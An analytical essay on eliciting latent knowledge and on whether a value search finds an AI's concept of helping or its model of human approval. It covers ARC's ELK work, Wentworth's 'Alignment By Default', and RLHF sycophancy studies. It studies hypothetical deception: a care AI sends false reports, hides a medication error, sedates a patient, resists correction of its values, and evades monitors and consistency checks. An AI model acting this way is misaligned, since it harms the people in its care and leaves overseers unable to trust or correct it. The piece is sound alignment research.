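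Once a concept has been located, the designers need only its address to pick it out. Specifying one entry out of a million takes about 20 bits (log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9), whether the entry represents helping or a person's verdict on it. The penalty therefore favors neither concept. It could wrongly favor the verdict if the AI's concept of helping were spread over many entries while the verdict, which leads to a single word, occupied one.

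A penalty on computation time would favor the translator if the simulator has to work out what a person would think, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But working out a person's view may take fairly little computation for the questions that come up in training, and looking things up in a predictor with 10¹³ nodes may take a lot. Christiano and colleagues still find this remedy more hopeful than the complexity penalty, because a clever set of training cases might force the simulator to make inferences that need more computation. That approach doesn't help with a concept located inside an AI if the AI's world model routinely predicts people's reactions, because the model has then already computed both its own conclusion and the human one, and reading either takes little computation.

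Training could also penalise a reporter for depending on *downstream* variables, which the predictor computes late. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips some time later. A translator can report that the diamond is gone once the predictor has worked out the theft, but a simulator can't answer until the predictor has also worked out whether anyone will notice.

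The order can also be reversed. In the counterexample, a very careful robber first rigs the camera so that nobody could ever detect a theft, and takes the diamond only if the rigging works. The predictor can then predict that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can predict whether it is. A reporter that outputs "yes" at that point saves time, but it is wrong if the robber takes the diamond.

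Something similar could happen with helping. If a cheerful man with a film crew pulls up beside the stranded driver, an AI might confidently predict what viewers will say well before it can tell whether his spare tire is usable. So whether the candidate becomes active early or late in a single scene is weak evidence of which concept it is. Designers could still compare the order of activation across many scenes, and nothing would have trained the judgment variable to become active early.

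Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising a reporter that would work with many different predictors. A simulator would, because it needs only the video. But it could avoid the penalty by checking whether it was attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsensical answers if it was not. The idea has no direct counterpart in evocation, because the address of a concept in one network does not locate that concept in another.

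### Consistency checks

People might also catch a simulator by comparing its answers in different cases. If two break-ins were nearly identical, and the reporter mentioned tampering only in the one where people could see it, they would have reason to suspect it was a simulator.

Christiano and colleagues give a subtler example. When the vault takes a certain innocent-looking action, there is a 49% chance that it tampers with its camera and a 1% chance that it saves the diamond. The predictor has learned these probabilities, but a person believes that each is 1%. The diamond will look safe in about half the cases, and a person who sees it looking safe will think the two explanations equally likely. The simulator will therefore output probabilities of about 25% for tampering, about 25% for the diamond being safe, and almost zero for both. If the two were independent, the chance of both would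 be about 6% (0.25 × 0.25).

The direct translator gives a 49% probability of tampering, 1% of a safe diamond and about 0.5% of both, as expected if the two are independent (0.49 × 0.01 ≈ 0.005). In the simulator's answers, if one explanation of the video is true, the other is less likely, because the simulator infers the cause from the video, as a person would.

If training penalised such patterns, the counterexample would be a simulator that learned which patterns people check for and removed them from its answers. Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this counterexample far from watertight, and it is even weaker when applied to a concept located inside an AI. The variable for human judgment forms because it helps to predict people, so the patterns should still be there when designers look for them.

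However, they would have to check for consistency only after the search was finished. If they tried candidates until one passed, they would be selecting for the appearance of consistency, though much less strongly than training does. They would also have to find a second concept, such as "somebody is faking this", and that search could likewise find the AI's model of human judgment instead of its own concept.

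### Two proposals from the ELK prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose solutions. It received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, according to its *ELK prize results*. ARC sorted most of the entries into families and explained how each could fail.

One family of proposals trains a reporter by rewarding answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the predictor's internal state changes. For example, two futures could produce identical videos even though the diamond is safe in one and somebody has stolen it and hacked the camera in the other. A human simulator would give the same answers for both futures, while a direct translator's answers would differ, so the reward should favour the translator.

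The Alignment Research Center responds with a simulator that is partly random. Where a person would consider several stories possible, the simulator picks one, using the predictor's internal state as a random seed. Its answers then differ between the two futures, but the difference has nothing to do with where the diamond is.

A judgment variable is unlikely to behave like this, because random variation would make it worse at predicting people. Designers could therefore show the AI two scenes that look the same to every onlooker, one with a damaged spare and one with a sound spare, and see whether the candidate's activity differs. The AI would have to expect the damage to stay secret, because otherwise its forecast of what people will eventually say would differ too. A difference in activity wouldn't be enough to identify helping, since the activity of the AI's concept of a damaged tyre would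 also differ between the scenes.

Another family of proposals aims to prevent the reporter from modelling minds. A human simulator has to reason much as people do, so a second network with access to its internal activity should be able to use that activity to predict people's behaviour. Training could penalise the reporter whenever the second network succeeded.

ARC's counterexample is a human simulator with scrambled workings. Many cryptographers think it is possible to rewrite a program so that its code reveals almost nothing you couldn't learn by running it. A simulator rewritten this way would still give the answers people would give, but it would be useless to the second network. It might also remain simpler and faster than a direct translator.

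This counterexample seems far-fetched for a located concept, because there is no obvious reason ordinary learning would scramble a world model's predictions about people. The remedy has another problem there, which is that removing the AI's model of minds would damage its concept of helping. Whether an act helps depends partly on what the other person wants. For example, an AI that couldn't tell whether the driver wanted the wheel removed would struggle to distinguish a rescue from a theft.

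The designers also could not reject a candidate merely because it helped predict people's judgments. The helping variable predicts them very well, since it matches the label in 960 of the thousand clips. The designers could tell which variable they had only from the other 40 clips.

### Several reporters at once

Christiano and colleagues also say that if they were given a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. That way, only one reporter would have to detect each problem.

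Byrnes's designers could similarly locate the concept of helping separately in films, cartoons and written stories, and give a plan a high valence only if all the concepts they found were active. A plan that only looked helpful would fail as long as one of the concepts tracked real help. A plan that helped but looked bad would also fail if any of them tracked human judgment, so the AI would miss some good opportunities. This would give no protection if every search returned the same mixture of helping and human judgment, which could easily happen if similar people chose all the examples.

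### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

In the 2021 report, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) is an account by a visitor who thought ELK made sense as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models. By then, ARC had changed direction and organised its work around what it calls the *matching sampling principle*.

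Researchers can estimate how a neural network behaves by running it on many random inputs and counting the results, or by working from its internal structure. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work by current and former ARC researchers, presents the principle as a conjecture that the structural method can always do at least as well as the random one. The talk's summary suggests that the conjecture, if true, could give a formal definition of what it means to understand a network's mechanism.

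The approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that Christiano and colleagues found most exciting in 2021 was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers are consistent because they reveal relationships that already exist in the predictor, while a human simulator searches for a consistent story. Christiano and colleagues couldn't say exactly what would count as a "reason" of this kind, but a precise theory of how networks produce their outputs might supply a definition. Such a theory might also let designers ask whether a located concept became active because somebody was being helped or because a person would say that somebody was being helped.

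ARC still hopes to apply its theory to alignment. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director plans to spend six months finding mechanistic explanations of what networks do, and then using them to detect and address misalignment. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, examines several difficulties with the wider programme.

A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in a post on its site that the group's conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was its fastest since at least 2022. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), much of what is now central to the agenda is missing from the overview that ARC published in 2024.

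The experiments are still far from a world model that represents tyres and strangers. The Alignment Research Center has launched a public competition with the contest platform AIcrowd to improve its estimation methods on multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. The networks in the competition have random weights and no training, so they contain neither a concept of helping nor a model of human judgment.

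## What would an AI do if its model of human judgment were rewarded?

Suppose the designers have picked out the judgment variable by mistake, their checks have missed the error, and the AI now puts a high valence on whatever activates that variable. Usually nobody would notice, because most things that people call helping are helping. But some plans raise the judgment variable without raising the AI's own variable for helping, and a capable planner will come across many of them.

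### How a plan gains or loses appeal

When the AI considers a plan, its world model predicts what would happen, and the located concept becomes active to the extent that the prediction fits it. The more active the concept is, the higher the plan's valence.

Take an AI that looks after an old man at home after a stroke. His daughter lives abroad and reads a report that the AI writes every evening. His exercises hurt, and he complains about them to her on the phone. Assume that the located concept has a valence of 10 and that its activity runs from 0 to 1. With invented numbers, two plans might compare like this:

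| Plan | Helping activity | Judgment activity | Valence if designers rewarded helping | Valence if they rewarded judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the exercises and explain why | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9 | 5 |
| Drop the exercises and report a restful day | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 8 |

The two systems, the helping AI and the judgment AI, have the same world model, so both predict that the man will walk badly without the exercises. This prediction removes most of the second plan's appeal for the helping AI, but it matters to the judgment AI only if the daughter will notice his walking and blame the care.

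The judgment AI tries out plans and keeps some in which the daughter believes something false. It can do this without wanting to deceive her.

### Two AIs and one patient

Over a longer period, their behaviour might look like this.

| Situation | Helping AI | Judgment AI |
|---|---|---|
| A missed dose would make him visibly ill by evening | Gives the dose on time | Gives the dose on time |
| He has a sore on his heel, which video calls don't show | Treats it | Treats it if the daughter is likely to find out |
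| The AI gave him the wrong pill, with no visible effect so far | Calls the doctor | Says nothing, unless the doctor would find out anyway |
| A sedative would make him calm and smiling on calls, but weaker | Withholds it | Gives it and reports that he is in good spirits |

The first row probably describes most of the work. Caring for the man well and describing it accurately is often the easiest way to satisfy his daughter, especially while the AI has few other ways to influence her. A trial period of ordinary days could therefore go perfectly with either system. The two would also spend their time differently. The judgment AI gains nothing from an extra hour of care that nobody will hear about, but it may gain a lot from spending that hour on the evening report.

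The helping AI isn't automatically honest either. If it expected the daughter to move her father to a worse nursing home if she learned of the sore, it might leave the sore out of the report too, though it would still treat it. Designers who want honesty would have to reward it separately, which is one reason to use several thought assessors.

### The paper moon

Byrnes thinks an AI that values a concept such as human flourishing would not tamper with its own mind to believe that everyone is flourishing and then stop work. He explains why with the moon-lover. If a villain threatened to blow up the moon, a person who loved it would not arrange to believe that "the moon" was a circle of white paper taped to the ceiling. Altering one's own beliefs takes planning, and the person would judge the plan by their current concept of the moon. By that concept, the real moon would still be gone, and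 there would be a piece of paper on the ceiling.

A commenter on the 2023 plan objected that people fail at this all the time. Under stress they settle for an easier version of what they wanted, and some who say they value peace and harmony merely avoid conflict. Byrnes agrees that an AI could fail in some of these ways, but his argument is about deliberate self-deception by an agent that can tell the moon from the paper.

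Within that scope the argument seems sound, and it applies equally to the judgment AI. That AI would gain nothing by deluding itself that the daughter was satisfied, because it would foresee her real dissatisfaction. It therefore has good reason to model her accurately, and her father too, since his condition affects what she might discover.

The argument doesn't protect the daughter, though. When the judgment AI sends her a false report, she ends up with a false belief while the AI's own beliefs stay accurate. The plan succeeds by the AI's present concept, because its goal is her judgment and she really will say that her father is in good hands. The same false belief would be only an imitation of the helping AI's goal.

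The same reasoning makes the mistake hard to undo. The commenter pointed out that someone who already counts the paper as a moon wouldn't want to start protecting a rock far out of reach instead. If designers offered to correct the judgment AI's values, it would assess the offer by its current values. It would foresee that the correction would lead it to upset the daughter with bad news about heels and pills, which would give it a reason to resist.

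### Pleasing people now or later

Byrnes considers an AI with a goal of this kind in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He imagines asking an AGI how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The AGI is ruthless, meaning that it pursues one goal without scruples. If that goal is "the humans will be pleased with my answer in the short-term", he expects it to try to convince people rather than to be correct. He argues that wrong answers to this question can convince people, since alignment experts disagree with one another so much. If the goal is that people will be pleased in the long term, he expects worse, because the AGI would try to take over the world and brainwash them.

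The judgment AI faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If its concept tracks what the daughter will say tonight, it will write soothing reports. If it tracks what she will say in ten years, anything she learns by then could change her judgment, so the AI has a reason to control who talks to her and what records survive. A longer horizon rules out simple lies that she would discover within a week, but it makes controlling her sources more valuable.

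How far this carries over depends on how ruthless the AI is. Byrnes's 2023 suggestion of setting every other valence to zero would make an AI nearly ruthless. An AI that also cared about honesty would have a reason not to give a flattering report. Byrnes himself concludes that an AGI needs scrupulous honesty and sincere helpfulness among its goals.

It also matters whose verdict the concept represents. In Byrnes's dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist points out that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, or to Jesus, without wanting to brainwash the cartoon character. If the AI's concept were the verdict of an imagined onlooker who sees everything, doctoring the evening report would achieve nothing, because the onlooker would already have seen the heel. Byrnes thinks motives of this sort can survive a huge imbalance of power, though only in certain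 setups. There is no particular reason to expect a search that used real labellers and ordinary clips to find the all-seeing onlooker instead of the ordinary one.

### What training for approval did to language models

Nobody has built either AI, but developers have long trained language models on human approval. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A *reward model* learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward applies to the model's output and not to a concept inside it, so experiments on RLHF show how training for approval can affect that output. They can't show that a model contains a judgment variable, or that it represented its answers as wrong.

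The clearest experiment is now dated. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, small by today's standards. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

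They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the outputs, allowing 3 minutes per question and 10 minutes per program. The judges earned more for being right and didn't know which outputs came from the model after RLHF.

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
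| Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. With the specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance.

The question-answering model had learned to invent more plausible evidence, including statistics, and to argue consistently for wrong answers where it had previously contradicted itself. The programming model wrote tangled code, which led judges to rely on tests. Its wrong programs often passed every test the judges wrote, though it had never seen those tests in training. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazy.

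Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of a proxy for human approval. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This comparison is the experiment's closest match to the two carers, and it suggests that the flawed reward caused the harm, rather than RLHF itself. The short time limits probably made the judges easier to fool, and the experiment didn't test how well experts with several hours would have done.

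### Where sycophancy comes from

Later research has focused on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Sycophancy is common. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 11 models that protected a user's self-image 45 percentage points more than people did. The models also affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases.

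RLHF is the obvious possible cause of sycophancy, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which it would increase it. In the paper's idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than correcting ones.

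Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. At β = 1 the rate rises to 54% (0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7)), and at β = 3 it reaches 90%. With the rewards swapped, β = 1 would lower it to 14%. A small bias in people's ratings can therefore become a large bias in the model's behaviour. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments. They also derive a penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy.

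In three small open models, however, most of the measured sycophancy was present before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Once the models had learned to imitate example conversations, but before any preference training, they scored at least 92% as high as they would after it. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In one model, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions (11.7 points) came from a later stage that used automatically checkable rewards.

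This doesn't entirely rule out human approval as a cause. In all three models, the preferred answers in the preference data leaned more towards sycophancy than the rejected ones. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the example conversations came from larger models that had themselves been through preference training, so approval may have shaped those conversations indirectly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that the pressure towards agreement in preference data is uneven, and that people often favour agreement most strongly where it is appropriate.

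A model can learn flattery by imitation, so a flattering model isn't proof that someone rewarded its idea of human approval. Training on approval also doesn't necessarily make a model much more flattering, at least at the strengths these developers used. The experiment on misleading answers is still the better guide to how the judgment AI would behave, because it compared approval with the truth in cases where judges struggled to tell what was true.

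### Could the harm stay small?

Optimising weakly might help, because an AI that considers only five ordinary ways to spend the morning may never think of the sedative. But Shapira and colleagues point out that a good result under weak optimisation is a poor guide to strong optimisation, because a few answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the trend. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while 95% of agreeing answers get 0 and the most flattering 5% get 4. If agreement starts at 30%, it falls to 28% at an optimisation strength of β = 0.1, then rises to 37% at β = 1 and about 90% at β = 2. Designers who checked only at β = 0.1 would conclude that the reward discouraged flattery. A readout used as a reward may also stop tracking what it tracked when the designers found it.

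Another way to limit the damage is to make the AI risk-averse, so that it prefers a modest but certain reward to a gamble on seizing power. A commenter proposed this in reply to Byrnes's 2026 post. Byrnes answered that a company which grades plans by how they sound would still get plans that sound good. Rewarding the AI only once the results are in wouldn't help if the first sign of bad advice is a catastrophe. Risk aversion might keep the judgment AI from taking over the household, but it wouldn't discourage soothing reports, which carry little risk.

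Better-informed judges would narrow the gap directly. If a nurse examined the man every week and told his daughter what she found, the judgment AI would have to treat the heel. Byrnes's optimist argues similarly in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that a sycophantic AI can still be useful on tasks that people can check. The pessimist replies that no such task would be enough to protect the world from a dangerous superintelligence, and Byrnes's own summary leans toward the pessimist's view. Checking looks much more promising for home care. But the AI can include the nurse in its plans, and the more her visits affect the verdict, the more it gains by influencing when she comes and what she sees.

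Byrnes's other safeguard is to detect *edge cases*, situations in which the AI's concepts and preferences no longer give a clear answer. He is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could spot them. The signs might include very uncertain scores from a thought assessor, scores from different assessors that conflict in new ways, valence that swings as the AI attends to different aspects of a plan, or a world model that has settled on something to which it assigns a very low probability.

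Byrnes is much less sure what should happen next. The simplest response is conservatism, in which the monitor forces the plan's valence to be negative and the AI drops it. Byrnes accepts an AI that sometimes freezes, as long as it isn't in charge during an emergency such as an aeroplane fire. If it froze all the time, programmers would reduce the conservatism until the AI did something useful, and he doesn't know whether the remaining conservatism would keep anyone safe. Alternatively, the monitor could shut the AI down and let programmers inspect the thought and set its valence by hand, but he doubts that interpretability tools will be good enough.

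Neither response would do much about the judgment AI, because a reassuring report about a neglected patient isn't necessarily an edge case. The AI can be quite certain that the daughter will believe the report, and the located concept responds strongly and steadily. The monitor might catch the plan if a separate honesty assessor gave a conflicting result, provided that assessor tracked honesty and not the appearance of it.

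Byrnes also considers an AI that sincerely wants to ask people when it is unsure. He argues that "seek clarification" is another abstract concept with edge cases, such as a drunk supervisor or a leading question, and that no independent mechanism would correct the AI if it handled them badly. A judgment AI would have a use for leading questions. For example, it could ask the daughter whether she would like her father to have a more restful week, and she would probably say yes.

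## Which of the two is a search more likely to find?

How often designers would end up with something like the judgment AI depends on which variable their search tends to find. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a hopeful case in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He puts the chance that AI would turn out aligned if developers simply kept using their existing methods at about 10%. He is concerned with human values as a whole and with ordinary neural networks, but he faces the same question as Byrnes's designers, because a system trained on data from people could learn either its own concept of those values or a model of how people produced the data.

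### Why values might be easy to find

Wentworth starts with a simulation that tracks every molecule in a few people. It would predict everything they do, so in one sense it contains their values. But nobody could use those values as a goal without knowing how to work them out from the molecules. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest contains trees, but no part of it stands for "tree".

Neural networks trained for prediction often have such a part, a single neuron or a direction in the activity of a few neurons that responds to trees. This happens across a variety of designs and datasets. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a concept that many different learners would form because it summarises what matters for prediction at a distance. The exact position of each cell in a tree has almost no effect on anything across the field, because the random motion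 of the air in between wipes out the signal. A network can't track every molecule, so it keeps the summary.

Wentworth thinks human values could be a natural abstraction even though evolution put them together haphazardly, since trees are just as messy inside and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He thinks values are part of the summary of a person, roughly as branching patterns are for a tree. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would contain a simple representation of human values.

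He later added that he is fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values themselves, which vary between cultures far more than the idea of a tree does. He said almost everyone he had talked to about the post had missed this distinction. Helping probably falls in between. People in most places would recognise that the stranger with the spare tyre is helping, but they might disagree about the friend who lends money to a gambler.

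One reviewer of the post thinks naturalness is a matter of degree and depends on the learner's built-in biases as well as on the world. People can form the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part", but they almost never think of it. If someone who doesn't speak your language points at two power outlets in turn, you will think of power outlets, not of places to keep a screwdriver away from.

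This is useful when a search only has to choose between helping and some contrived alternative, but less useful when the alternative is the judgment variable, which is not contrived. What onlookers think of the stranger affects whether they thank him, film him or call the police, so summarising their opinion would also help a learner predict what people do.

### Data too poor to reveal its source

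Wentworth next imagines developers training a system on data about what people want. This data is only a proxy for human values, and a capable learner would normally fit the proxy. But Wentworth supposes the data is so noisy that human values and the process that produced the data both fit it, so the data alone doesn't settle which one the system will learn.

But if the learner can draw on a model that already represents human values in a simple way, it can score well by using them directly. It could score better by modelling how the developers collected the data, but they hope the noise will keep it from ever discovering this. If that works, the system ends up using human values to approximate the developers' proxy for them.

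For this to work, the data must be good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal the details of its collection. Wentworth says there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions. He expects most of the objectives that developers actually use to fail, because even a little data would be enough to tell them apart from real values. Developers might still succeed by trying many objectives and keeping the AIs that seem to do what people want. However, this makes the developers' own judgment the proxy and favours AIs that merely appear to work, which he considers the most likely way for the path to fail.

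Wentworth gives this part of the argument a 10–20% chance, assuming the values have a simple place. Multiplying by the 70% chance that they do gives 7–14%, which is consistent with his overall figure of about 10%. He thinks the chance of it working in the long term is perhaps half that.

He also considers skipping the training and looking for the values inside the network, which is closer to Byrnes's plan. He finds this reasonably plausible but doubts that it would be simple, partly because nobody knows what kind of mathematical object human values are, so researchers might find them without recognising them. This is less of a problem for helping, because designers at least know they want something that is active when somebody is being helped.

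### The concepts of what people say

A commenter on the post raised the most important objection, which is that an AI that is extremely good at prediction will probably have a concept of human values and also separate concepts of what various groups of people say about values. If the data comes from what people say, these other concepts will fit it better than the concept of human values does. Having many of them also makes it more likely that at least one fits best.

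Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI has concepts of ten groups' opinions, and each has a 20% chance of fitting the data better than the AI's concept of human values does. If those chances were independent, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of the ten fits better (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real groups overlap a great deal, so the chance would be lower.

Wentworth agreed, saying this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if natural abstractions exist. He confirmed that his 10–20% estimate basically came from this problem. So the main proponent of the hopeful case also thinks that training on human data will usually find the wrong concept.

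The reviewer with the power outlets raised a related problem with searching by words, as in Byrnes's plan. Such a search doesn't require values to be a natural abstraction, but people use the phrase "human values" in contradictory ways. The reviewer expects that an AI that maximised the YouTube version would produce displays of virtue and do little good. The reviewer considers Wentworth's 10% much too high.

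The commenter's objection assumes that a search will find whichever concept fits better. It may not if the fit is only slightly better and the learner also favors simple explanations, so we should estimate how much better the fit would be.

### A thousand clips with careless labellers

In the earlier set of 1,000 clips, helping and judgment differ on 40. Suppose the labellers also make random slips, so that 10% of the labels are the opposite of what people would judge. The judgment variable then matches 900 labels, or 90%. The helping variable matches 864 of the 960 labels where the two agree, and 4 of the 40 where they differ, because slips reversed those 4 labels. Its total is 868, or 86.8%.

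A gap of 3.2 percentage points looks small, but it amounts to strong evidence. The 960 clips say nothing about which variable the labels follow, because both predict the same label. On each of the 40, a label that agrees with judgment is nine times as likely if the labels follow judgment as it is if they follow helping (0.9 against 0.1). About 36 labels will agree with judgment and 4 with helping, so the evidence in favour of judgment is

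(36 − 4) × log₂(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 101 bits

A learner that prefers simple explanations can be pictured as halving an explanation's starting odds for every extra bit needed to describe it. It would therefore favor the helping variable only if the judgment variable took over 101 more bits to describe. The address of an entry takes only 20 bits, about a fifth of that, so simplicity can't make up the difference if each variable occupies a single entry.

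If only one clip distinguished the variables, it would provide about 2.5 bits of evidence on average, and a modest difference in simplicity could outweigh that. With a 20-bit advantage in simplicity, the helping variable could still be favored after seven such clips but not after eight.

More noise also weakens the evidence, as the table shows for 40 differing clips.

| Labels flipped at random | Labels that match judgment | Labels that match helping | Evidence for judgment |
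|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 260 bits |
| 10% | 90.0% | 86.8% | 101 bits |
| 30% | 70.0% | 68.4% | 20 bits |
| 40% | 60.0% | 59.2% | 4.7 bits |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 bits |

Random noise in the labels narrows the gap between the two variables but never reverses it. At 50% noise the gap disappears, but only because the labels no longer carry any information.

The row for 40% shows that Wentworth's window can exist, at least in an example this tidy. There, the helping variable needs to be only about 5 bits simpler than judgment. The labels still rule out unrelated concepts, since one that disagreed with people's judgment on half of the clips would fit about 54 bits worse than helping.

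The window closes again as the dataset grows, because the evidence for judgment increases with the number of clips while any advantage in simplicity stays the same size. With 100,000 clips and the same 40% noise, the variables would differ on 4,000 clips, and the evidence for judgment would rise to 468 bits. To stay in the window, developers would have to keep their dataset small and noisy, but they usually want a large, clean one.

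The slips must also be unpredictable. If one labeller tends to press the wrong button at the end of a shift, and the AI can tell who made each label and when, then a concept of that labeller's button presses would match more than 900 labels and fit better than either variable.

All of this concerns a search that picks the best-fitting variable. Subtracting averages gains nothing at all from noise. With 10% of the labels flipped, the located direction for the thousand clips becomes

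d = 0.74h + 0.80j

Without the slips it was 0.92h + 1.00j. Both parts have shrunk by a fifth, so their proportions are unchanged.

### Getting the labels right

If 40 clips cause the whole problem, designers might try to label those clips correctly. Christiano and colleagues discuss this in an appendix on data errors. A human simulator can copy any systematic error that people make, and so score better than a direct translator. Yudkowsky saw this as the main difficulty. He expected that a sufficiently powerful AI would always predict the labels best by modeling the person who gives them.

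Christiano and colleagues are less worried, because they think people can avoid or tolerate errors in many ways and because training could produce a human simulator even from perfect data. If designers found a method that favoured the direct translator when the data was perfect, it would still do so if the data contained a small number of errors. They call this allowance a margin of error. In the clip example, an advantage of 20 bits gave a margin of seven clips.

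They suggest several ways to stay within it. One is to penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong. The procedure generates an alternative answer and penalises the original by 1 if it is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and by 0 otherwise. A reporter then gains nothing by copying people's arbitrary preferences. For the concept of helping, this would remove most of the borderline cases from the data, including the loan to the gambler.

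Another is to train an AI critic to point out how a person's judgment might be mistaken. In the case of the stranded driver, the critic might ask whether anyone has inspected the spare. People would often withdraw their verdict, which does no harm as long as enough confident verdicts remain. Christiano and colleagues expect the critic's job to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both what will happen and what people will think. They say an error rate like one in a billion might be necessary, and don't consider it extraordinary. That standard seems more reasonable for judging whether a diamond is in a room than for judging whether somebody has been helped.

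Designers could also take situations in which a simulator and a translator should disagree, find the few training examples that most influenced the reporter's answers there, and relabel or discard them. In the clip example, discarding 33 of the 40 would bring the designers within a margin of seven. Relabelling is more powerful, because a clip labelled according to the facts becomes evidence for helping. If the designers relabelled 21 of the 40 correctly, the balance of evidence would shift towards helping.

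The new labels would at least make a search less likely to find the AI's concept of the original labellers' judgment. But they would also match what people would say after a careful check, and the AI may have a concept of that too.

Christiano and colleagues' last suggestion conflicts with Wentworth's argument. Learning from less data helps, because a learner that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. But Christiano and colleagues warn against getting this efficiency by letting the reporter reuse the predictor's internals, which include a model of people. Wentworth's hope depends on that reuse. Another reviewer of *Alignment By Default* defends it, arguing from learning theory that a system that already understands the world should need fewer labels to learn human values. The reviewer cautions that the system will still need some labels and an assumption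 about how they relate to the values. In the clip example, that assumption decides the outcome. A learner that assumed the labels were facts with random errors would settle on helping, provided nothing else it could consider fitted better.

### Removing the rival concepts first

In the exchange about what people say, a commenter suggested temporarily removing the concepts based on what people say before searching for human values. Those concepts may be easier to identify than the values themselves. The commenter didn't expect this to work, but it deserves a closer look.

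Judgment is probably easier to identify than helping. Designers can label clips for judgment just by asking people what they think, and even a mistaken verdict is a correct example of a verdict. Labelling clips for helping requires designers to know the facts, which they may get wrong. The 101 bits that count against a search for helping favour a search for judgment.

But if designers looked for the judgment variable by subtracting averages over the same clips, they would get the same mixture of h and j as before. Removing that mixture would also remove much of the helping variable. A classifier trained on people's verdicts would work better, because it could put all its weight on the judgment variable.

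Once they had the direction j, they could delete the part of the AI's activity that lies along it and search what is left. If h and j are at right angles, subtraction now gives 0.92h, which contains only the helping signal. If h and j overlap, the deletion also removes some of the helping signal. With a cosine of 0.8, for example, h keeps only 60% of its length, but what remains is still free of judgment.

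This works for one judgment variable. The AI may predict many other verdicts too, and missing one could spoil the search. The designers can ask ordinary onlookers for their verdicts, but they can't ask people who know everything relevant, because no such people exist. The AI might also store the same prediction in several places, or store it in a way that doesn't lie along a single direction.

After the designers remove the model of human judgment, other concepts might still fit the labels better than helping does. For example, a concept of scenes that look like helping could match nearly as many labels as the model of human judgment did. The designers would then have to remove that concept too, and they would eventually need a way to tell when to stop.

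A ban on modelling minds would permanently damage the AI's concept of helping, but the designers could fully reverse a temporary removal. They would still need to be careful about what they delete during the search, since deleting the AI's prediction of what onlookers will say is much less drastic than deleting its understanding of what the driver wants.

### Which facts the AI needs for prediction

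So far we have assumed that the AI has both variables from the start. How easily a search finds them also depends on what the AI learned to predict.

Keeping track of the damaged spare is very useful for an AI that predicts long videos, because the spare determines what happens at the next sharp bend. The onlookers' opinion of the stranger doesn't affect whether the car stays on the road. That opinion is more useful for an AI that mostly predicts written reactions to short clips. Training on long stretches of events should therefore make the AI's variables for the facts more prominent.

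This could influence the search without making the facts fit the labels any better, because stronger activity counts for more in a subtraction. Many classifiers also penalise large weights, which favours strong signals because they need only small weights. Designers could benefit somewhat without knowing exactly how strong each signal was, but they couldn't rely on this effect.

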